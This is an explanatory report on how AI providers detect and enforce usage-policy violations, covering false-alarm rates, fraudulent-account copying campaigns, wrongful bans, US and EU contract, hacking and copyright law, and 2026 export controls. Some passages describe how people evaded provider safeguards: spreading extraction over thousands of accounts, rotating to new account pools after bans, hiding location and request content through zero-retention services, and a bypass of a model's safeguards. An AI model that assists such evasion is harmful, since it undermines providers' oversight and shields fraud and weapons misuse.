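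The complaint about missing evidence was reasonable, since nobody outside Anthropic could check its estimate of 80–90%. Doubts about whether agents could do this kind of work look weaker now, because in 2026 Anthropic described several other groups that had used agents in a similar way. This time it published indicators of compromise for some of them. After one break-in, agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

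Most of this newer evidence still comes from Anthropic. Microsoft has published its own report on one method the Russian group used, infecting people's devices through hotel WiFi. That report supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but not necessarily its account of what Claude did.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few users break the rules. As an illustration, suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to violators. Its detector catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

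- Correct flags: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- Share of flags that are correct: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban more than ten innocent customers for each violator. As with identity checks, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent accounts but catches 70% of violators would flag 700 violators and 999 innocent accounts, and miss the other 300 violators.

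Human review helps, but it takes time. At ten minutes each, the original 10,940 flags would take one person about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Suppose the reviewers confirm 90% of the real violations and mistakenly confirm 2% of the false alarms. The provider would then ban 855 violators. It would still ban about 200 innocent customers, though far fewer than if it banned everyone flagged.

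Agents make false alarms more likely because they send so many requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, and each mistake is independent. Someone who sends 20 messages a day has about a 6% chance of at least one false flag in a month. A company whose agent makes 500 requests a day has a 78% chance. A provider that banned accounts after a single flag would soon lose many of its best customers.

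It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for a ban than for blocking one request. Anthropic tells users that a block by its real-time safeguards doesn't in itself indicate a violation. As an intermediate step, it asks users whose accounts show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country to verify their identity. It bans those who fail, but an honest user with the right documents can keep their account.

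### Fraudulent accounts and resale

A provider that examines one account at a time can miss an operation spread across thousands. In its 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI labs of secretly training their own models on Claude's answers. The table shows four of the campaigns. The last column is a rough average that assumes each operator spread the work evenly.

| Company accused | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account per day |
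|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | 850 |
| Zhipu | 273 | About 770,000 in ten days | 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 6 |

Anthropic made these attributions, and it competes with all four companies. But if the figures are even roughly right, volume is a poor warning sign. An account with six exchanges a day looks like ordinary personal use. Even 850 may not stand out, because a single instruction can lead an agent to make hundreds of tool calls.

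Anthropic therefore looks for connections between accounts and tries to trace them to one organisation so it can ban the whole network. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, which suggests that a campaign can extract a lot before a provider shuts it down.

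Anthropic also found a reseller's account that looked like a single customer but served more than a dozen unrelated ones. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi.

An account used in an attack may also belong to a victim. In one of the 2026 hacking cases, an attacker stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone checking the account's owner would have found a legitimate business.

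### What providers can't see

Each provider sees only the requests that reach its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, reported that more and more of the groups OpenAI disrupted seemed to use several AI models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), also from OpenAI, reported the same of a Chinese influence operator. If someone plans a fraud with one company's model and writes the messages with another's, neither company may see enough to be suspicious. Providers can share their findings, but usually only after one of them has recognised a problem.

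Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep the content of their requests. A hospital that sends patient records to a model has good reason to want this. Classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't compare it with the customer's earlier requests.

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that involved making a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform for life-science researchers in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform disguised its users' location and used a zero-retention service to hide what they asked. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and the platform's users continued to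 reach Claude through companies with zero-retention arrangements.

Violations are hardest to detect when every request looks acceptable. Anthropic found an app studio that had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters run by Claude, while advertising that all its users were human. In two weeks, over 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed that the studio was deceiving people for money.

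Scientific research poses a similar problem. Anthropic described two projects on toxins that could lead to new medicines or new poisons, and its classifier let most of the work through. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify what such a user intends, and that providers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

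Detection can still be useful when it only makes a violation harder. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best model, but gave up because the model's safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's staff then continued the campaign with an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

Nobody can calculate from the published figures what share of violations providers catch. Anthropic's transparency page reports the number of banned accounts but doesn't estimate how many violations the company missed. A provider could estimate this by hiring testers to commit realistic violations from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling its investigators which accounts they were. Outsiders would learn more from a result such as 60 caught out of 100 than from another total of banned accounts.

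### Wrongful bans and appeals

Users who think Anthropic has banned them by mistake can log in to the banned account and fill in an appeal form. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* promises a reply "as soon as we can". Subscribers and free users banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to download their data or delete their account.

The appeal figures give only a rough idea of how many bans are wrong. The 42,000 successful appeals in early 2026 amount to 0.4% of all bans, but 11% of appeals. The true error rate is probably between the two. Some innocent people don't bother to appeal, which makes 0.4% too low. But people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal, so 11% is probably too high. The success rate also more than tripled from late 2025, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them.

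A wrongful ban can deprive a business of much more than its chat history. In the online post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, someone whose company had lost access complained that its administrators couldn't see usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses too. The customer didn't know whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban, and had tried several times to contact Anthropic without getting an answer. This is one customer's unverified account, and Anthropic may have had a reason that the customer didn't know about or didn't mention.

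Providers must decide how much to tell users about the violations they detect. If Anthropic told a fraudster exactly which requests had revealed the fraud, the fraudster would avoid those requests next time. But a company that doesn't know what it did wrong can't fix the problem or write a convincing appeal. A reasonable compromise would be to name the rule and the approximate date of the violation, without revealing how the provider detected it.

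If one traveller abuses the travel firm's booking assistant and the provider bans the firm, the assistant stops working for every other traveller too. The firm could reduce this risk by watching for abuse and blocking individual travellers, and it could arrange a second provider in advance. But it couldn't open a new Anthropic account while its appeal is pending, because Anthropic's policy forbids getting around a ban with another account and makes no exception for someone who believes the ban was a mistake.

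## Would a court enforce the terms?

A provider can close an account without going to court. Anthropic's consumer terms let it cut off a customer without notice or a refund if it believes the customer has broken the terms. A customer who disagrees has to appeal to the company or sue it.

A provider needs a court if it wants money or an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something. It might want an injunction to stop a former customer from using answers they have already saved, since a ban can't do that. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, doubt that American courts would give providers much of this help. They advise providers to rely more on technical measures, and lawmakers to ban harmful uses by statute.

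### Who has agreed to the terms?

American courts usually accept that people can agree to an online contract without reading it, as long as the website gives reasonable notice and a conspicuous link. In 2024 people had to accept Claude's terms to open an account, while ChatGPT's home page, which people could use without logging in, only displayed a link to the terms. Henderson and Lemley think the courts' standard is too low, but they expect providers to meet it. Having an AI agent tick the box probably makes no difference, since US federal law lets software form a contract for a person if its action is legally attributable to that person.

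A contract binds only the parties to it, so the provider can't sue the travel firm's travellers under its usage policy. It can sue the firm if the firm promised not to permit violations. If the firm promised only "reasonable efforts", the provider would have to show that the firm did too little.

Even fewer people may have agreed to the licence of an open-weight model. Users often upload copies with the licence changed or missing, so people who download these copies may never see the original terms. Henderson and Lemley found one website that let visitors run Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, without showing them any terms.

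### What has the provider lost?

Suppose a man uses an AI agent to cheat pensioners out of $200,000. He has broken the provider's usage policy, but the pensioners have lost the money. Damages for breach of contract normally cover only the suing party's own loss. The provider might claim the cost of its investigation, but it normally couldn't recover the $200,000.

Anthropic's consumer terms address this problem in two ways. First, the customer must cover Anthropic's losses and legal fees that arise from a breach. If the pensioners sued Anthropic and won, the company could recover the money from the fraudster, provided it could find him and he hadn't spent it. Second, customers agree that breaking the rules on use would cause irreparable harm, and they give up the right to oppose an injunction or make Anthropic prove actual damage. A judge might give this clause some weight, but would probably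 still ask whether an injunction was justified.

The terms set no cap on the customer's duty to cover Anthropic's losses, but they cap Anthropic's own liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. For someone on a $200 monthly plan, that is $1,200.

The pensioners probably couldn't sue under the usage policy. In American law, an outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give them that right. Anthropic's consumer terms let its affiliates and suppliers rely on the limits on liability, but they don't give people harmed by a customer a right to enforce the terms. The pensioners could sue the man for fraud. They could also try to sue the provider for negligence, citing its ban on scams as evidence that it had foreseen the danger. They would also have to show that it had failed to take reasonable care.

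### Is breaking the terms a kind of hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and lets some victims sue. It also covers people who "exceed" the access they have, and for years many courts applied that provision to people who broke a website's terms.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court ruled that he hadn't exceeded his access, because the law covers entering parts of a computer that are closed to the user, and he had only misused a part that was open to him.

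A customer who asks a model to write scam emails is in much the same position as the officer. Henderson and Lemley argue that even tricking a model into answering a forbidden question isn't hacking, because the customer hasn't bypassed a password or any other barrier in the code. They acknowledge that other scholars think a trained refusal might count as a barrier. Their argument is stronger for downloaded models, since people who remove the safeguards already have the whole model.

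A provider would have a better case against someone who uses a stolen API key, and might also have one against a customer who comes back after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company had broken the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. That decision came before *Van Buren*, but a provider could still argue that a ban closes its whole service to the customer.

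Other laws against tampering seem less useful. The US Copyright Office takes the view that bypassing a model's guardrails doesn't violate the federal ban on breaking digital locks. In California, a claim for trespass to a computer requires evidence of injury to the owner's property, such as damage to a server. A user might cause such harm by flooding an API with requests, but not by asking for malware.

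### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best recent test involves a website's terms and another company's agent. The AI company Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the assistant, but the blocks failed, and Amazon sued in November 2025. Amazon called the assistant a security risk. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted shoppers to see its adverts, which agents ignore.

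EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* lists a breach of the terms of service among Amazon's original allegations against Perplexity. But Amazon based its request for an immediate injunction on the CFAA and the similar California law. A district judge granted the injunction in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit soon suspended the injunction and overturned it on 4 August.

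Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the court's reasoning. Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. Those servers never contact Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. Because the CFAA is also a criminal law, the court resolved doubts against liability. It worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

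The decision doesn't give every agent a right to enter every website. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) emphasises that the court ruled on the facts presented. Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser, much like Comet. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, so a website could argue that OpenAI's system contacts its servers directly. OpenAI could still reply that the user, not OpenAI, gains access, but it couldn't rely on the same technical facts as Perplexity.

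Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The Next Web's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse and accuses Perplexity of misleading a court* (2026) reported that the complaint relied on contract law rather than hacking law.

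That could help Amazon, but it has to show that Perplexity agreed to a contract. When Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, in September, its notice referred to Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". A shopper's agreement doesn't automatically bind the maker of the shopper's agent, just as the travel firm's agreement doesn't bind the traveller.

Parts of Amazon's case against Perplexity can proceed. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling lets Amazon try to prove those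 claims but doesn't decide whether Perplexity broke the law or a contract.

A model provider can stop an assistant immediately by not answering its requests, as Perplexity could with Comet. Amazon lacked that option, so it had to ask a court for help when its blocks on Comet failed.

### Does copyright law override the terms?

Henderson and Lemley's main argument is about copyright. In the United States, federal copyright law overrides claims under state law, including contract claims, if they amount to copyright under another name. The argument has four steps:

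1. A provider probably has no copyright in its model's answers, which have no human author, and may have none in the model's parameters.
2. Copyright law deliberately leaves such material free for others to copy.
3. A contract that forbids people to copy or reuse it would give the provider a right that Congress withheld.
4. A court should therefore refuse to enforce that part of the contract.

American courts disagree about the third step. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a telephone database. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone. The lyrics website Genius, which didn't own the lyrics, later tried to use its terms to stop Google from copying its transcriptions. In 2022, the Second Circuit in New York held that copyright law overrode Genius's claim.

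X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, ruled in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* that X couldn't use standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of users, to create its own private copyright system.

The table applies Henderson and Lemley's analysis to four kinds of terms. "Override" means that copyright law would defeat the claim.

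| Term | Courts that follow *ProCD* | Courts that reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for what you use | Override very unlikely | Override usually unlikely |
| Don't use the model to deceive people | Override unlikely | Uncertain; a specific rule has a better chance |
| Don't use the downloaded model commercially | Override unlikely | Override possible |
| Don't train a competing model on the answers | Override less likely, but other laws may defeat the term | Override likely |

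There is a strong argument against enforcing licences for open-weight models. Such a licence normally lets people copy the model on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them loses permission to copy. If the developer has no copyright in the parameters, people may not need its permission.

The copyright argument is much weaker against a usage policy's rules on agents. A rule requiring a letting agency to have someone review rejections has little to do with copying text. Also, a customer who calls a model through an API is buying a service that runs on the provider's computers, and a condition on using that service looks more like a gym's house rules than a private copyright. Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated between sophisticated companies. A contract like OpenAI's with Cursor would therefore be easier to enforce than the terms of a free ChatGPT account.

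An older case also suggests that a company can enforce its terms even when hacking law doesn't help it. LinkedIn failed to persuade the Ninth Circuit that hiQ, a data company, had probably broken the CFAA by collecting public profiles. But in November 2022 a district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake accounts. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment and an injunction against it.

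European law may be more favorable to providers on this point. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court considered a price comparison site that had taken flight data from Ryanair's website. It held that EU database law didn't stop Ryanair from restricting use of the data by contract, even if neither copyright nor the special EU database right protected the data. National law could still limit such a contract.

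### Bans on building competing models

Anthropic's consumer terms give customers whatever rights the company has in Claude's answers, but forbid them to use the service to develop competing products or models. Henderson and Lemley consider such bans the terms least likely to survive in court, partly because of copyright. A company can usually choose its customers, but making them promise not to compete is more likely to raise antitrust problems. Judges may also have little sympathy for a company that trains on other people's writing, calls that fair use, and then forbids others to train on its model's answers.

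The ban also doesn't bind people who get the answers from someone else. Suppose a researcher posts 100,000 of Claude's answers online, and a startup that has no agreement with Anthropic trains a model on them. Anthropic might have a claim against the researcher, though its terms let customers share answers in many situations.

The copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 are easier to challenge in court. If Anthropic could prove that the operators used fraudulent accounts or came back after being banned, it could sue over deception and unauthorised access without relying on its terms' ban on competition. But the companies it accused are in China, where it could be hard to collect damages awarded by an American court.

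### Consumers in the EU and UK

The EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive protects consumers from standard terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance against them. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, though the rest of the contract usually remains binding. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses nearly the same test. Neither protects the travel firm, because it is a business.

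These rules probably wouldn't stop a provider from banning a fraudster. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, such as letting a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, but it makes an exception for "serious grounds". A clause that lets a provider end a subscription for any reason is more vulnerable, even if the customer gets a partial refund. A clause that lets a provider change the service without giving a valid reason is also more vulnerable. Pandit found that the providers of all six AI services in her study could change them without notice.

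Clauses that make it harder for a consumer to go to court or defend a case are also suspect. A French subscriber could reasonably challenge a term that made her accept an injunction in advance or bring every dispute to San Francisco. Vague wording may help her too, because courts must interpret an unclear standard term in the consumer's favour. A private landlord accused of breaking OpenAI's human-review rule might benefit from this, since OpenAI doesn't define human review. But he would first have to show he was acting as a consumer and not running a business.

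### Have providers sued?

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley wrote that no model creator had tried to enforce its terms through damages or an injunction. That month, Microsoft sued a group in a federal court in Virginia. It accused the group of using stolen API keys to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, bypassing the safeguards, and reselling access to people who made harmful images.

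The court issued temporary orders that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants and said they were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case shows that a provider can get quick help from a court, even against people abroad. But Microsoft relied on laws against hacking and other misconduct, and had evidence of stolen credentials. A provider would find it much harder to win a similar order against a paying customer who had only skipped a human review.

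By late 2026, no American court appears to have awarded a model provider damages solely because a user broke its usage policy. Anthropic said that year that it had banned accounts to fight resellers and copying campaigns, but it reported no court judgments. OpenAI ended its contract with Cursor instead of asking a court to enforce it against SpaceX.

Providers have good reasons to avoid a test case. A ban is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, and a provider that sued might have to reveal how it detects violations. Henderson and Lemley add that many providers have themselves copied material from websites whose terms forbid it. If one of them persuaded a court to enforce such terms strictly, those websites could use the ruling against it.

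A term can influence customers even if nobody has tested it in court. A large company may follow a rule that might not hold up because a legal dispute would cost more than complying, and the company could lose access to the model during the dispute. A fraudster using a stolen API key has much less reason to comply.

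## Does any law require usage restrictions or user verification?

No US or EU law in force in late 2026 requires AI providers to check every user's identity, and none limits how long an agent may work or how many agents a customer may run. China does require identity checks. Governments can also cut off access directly, whatever a provider's terms allow. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

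### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, Fable 5 to all customers and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to only a few Project Glasswing partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's staff, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

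Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Officials were also worried because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could give users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

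People close to Anthropic dispute this. One of them says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The same person says Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tried the same task on older and weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit in Amazon's report, according to the same source. If so, withdrawing Fable denied attackers almost nothing in the report. But officials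 may have been more worried about future bypasses. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced them that more dangerous ones were close.

A ban based on nationality was a poor remedy for a weak safeguard, since an American criminal could use the same bypass. The dispute ended with a new safeguard classifier that applied to all users regardless of nationality. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to some future models and quick reports of serious misuse.

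Commerce let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Reuters' reporting in Ukrainian.

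OpenAI received no such order, but at the government's request that month it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and delayed the full launch, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

### Is using a model an export?

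Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence because it might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies about specific buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

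It isn't clear that Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt, because the model's parameters stay on its servers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three Commerce opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked this power.

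The government has two plausible replies. First, export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so some of a model's answers might count as technology. Rozenshtein takes this argument seriously, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers.

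Second, Commerce could argue that access amounts to handing over the model, because someone who collects enough answers can train a copy. Harvard Law Review compares this with giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States, which isn't an export under these rules even though a skilled person might be able to reconstruct the source code. The copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 make the government's worry realistic, but they don't change the legal definition.

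No court has decided whether Commerce has this power. Legion, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after Commerce rescinded the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so Commerce can still claim the power. Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that individual orders like this can add up to a set of rules that nobody has debated in public.

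A nationality rule would be especially awkward for agents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such controls could also cover people who reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or autonomous agents. If the travel firm's booking assistant ran on Fable, the firm, which has eight employees, might have to check every traveller. A passport wouldn't be enough, because the export rules don't count permanent US residents as foreign, so travellers with foreign passports might also have to show immigration papers. The assistant could serve a Portuguese woman with a green card but not her sister visiting from Lisbon.

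### What existing laws demand

The table covers the main laws that apply to providers or their business customers. "Limits on agents" means rules on what a system may do without a person involved.

| Law | Main duty | User verification | Limits on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document any usage policy | No | No |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Reduce the most serious risks; staged access is one option | No | No |
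| EU data protection law | Restrict fully automated decisions with serious effects on people | No | Yes, for those decisions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Provide human oversight and keep logs | No | Yes, for listed uses |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | No |
| New York and Illinois safety laws | Publish safety information and report incidents | No | No |
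| UK Online Safety Act | Keep children away from pornography | Age only | No |
| China's rules on AI-generated content | Check users' real identities | Yes | No |

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to include its acceptable use policy in two sets of documents, one that regulators can ask to see (Annex XI) and one for businesses that build the model into their own products (Annex XII). Neither annex specifies what the policy has to prohibit, and the documentation form in the EU's code of practice lets a provider state that it has no such policy. Most free open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

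The code, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, gives examples of ways to reduce risk. One is staged access, such as opening an API only to vetted users at first. OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's cyber programme fit this description, but providers can choose other measures that reduce the risk enough.

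European limits on AI agents come mostly from rules about automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, normally bars companies from relying on automation alone for decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A letting agency in Dublin could break this rule if it let an AI agent reject 190 applicants by itself. There are exceptions, such as when an applicant has explicitly consented, but the applicant can then still ask for a human to step in. European regulators also say that human involvement has to be meaningful, so having a manager approve all 190 rejections in two minutes might not satisfy the law.

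The AI Act will add rules for systems it lists as high-risk, which include software that screens job applicants. A staffing company will have to assign people with the training and authority to oversee its agent, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Private renting isn't on the high-risk list, so the duties may not apply to the letting agency, although OpenAI and Anthropic both cover housing in their policies.

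American states have focused on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When developers release a new model, they must publish any general restrictions on its use, but the law doesn't require specific restrictions. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

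*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. Under SB 53, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. A company that promised in its framework to vet users of a dangerous model would have to do so. New York's RAISE Act will require similar disclosures and incident reports from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

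Age checks are the most common kind of mandatory verification in Western countries, but they apply only to certain content. Since July 2025, the UK has required effective age checks on services that provide pornography, including AI tools that generate it. California's companion chatbot law protects users the company knows are children but doesn't require the company to check everyone's age. None of these rules would require the travel firm to check its customers.

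These laws can also conflict with privacy rules. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group, complained that some states require age verification but restrict the personal information a company may collect or keep to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). One answer is to have a separate company check the user's age and tell the provider only whether they passed, as Anthropic does with Yoti.

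Chinese law goes much further. China's 2023 rules on synthetic content, which cover generated text as well as images, require providers to verify users' real identities, for example by phone number or identity card. Chinese phone numbers are tied to identity documents, so confirming a number by text message can be enough. Separate rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal use to warn, suspend or otherwise act against the user, keep records, and report the use to the authorities. Chinese law therefore requires some of the enforcement that American providers choose to do under their own policies.

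China also introduced rules on human-like AI services on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to identify children and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The rules mainly concern companion chatbots and don't prevent a coding agent from running overnight.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to find out which customers were foreign, verify their identities and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

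Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised the rule by late 2026. The rule rested partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so a future version of the rule could still include them.

The proposal was designed for companies that rent out computers on which customers can run software they choose. It probably wouldn't cover someone who only sends prompts to Claude or ChatGPT. But it would cover a foreign criminal who downloaded an open-weight model and rented an American server to run it. The criminal could still use their own hardware or a server in another country.

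### The federal bills and the White House accord

By early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on the most powerful models, would make developers publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). These duties concern developers' own practices more than checking who their customers are.

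The original bill would also have stopped states from adding requirements on audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stronger state laws remain in force (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

Two other proposals would affect agents more directly. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down, which could include cutting off users. Anthropic showed in June that it can already do this with models on its own servers. Developers would find the duty much harder to meet for open-weight models.

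The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September, comes closest to a verification rule for agents. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, for guidelines on tracking agents, monitoring their actions and verifying who built them. If the travel firm's assistant opened an airline's website, for example, the airline might be able to confirm which company built the assistant. That could help the airline trace a badly behaved agent, but it wouldn't identify the traveller. Guidelines usually don't bind companies unless another law or a contract requires compliance.

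Senators have discussed requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against harm and letting the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court (Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). Anthropic's draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would require the government to get a judge's order before blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

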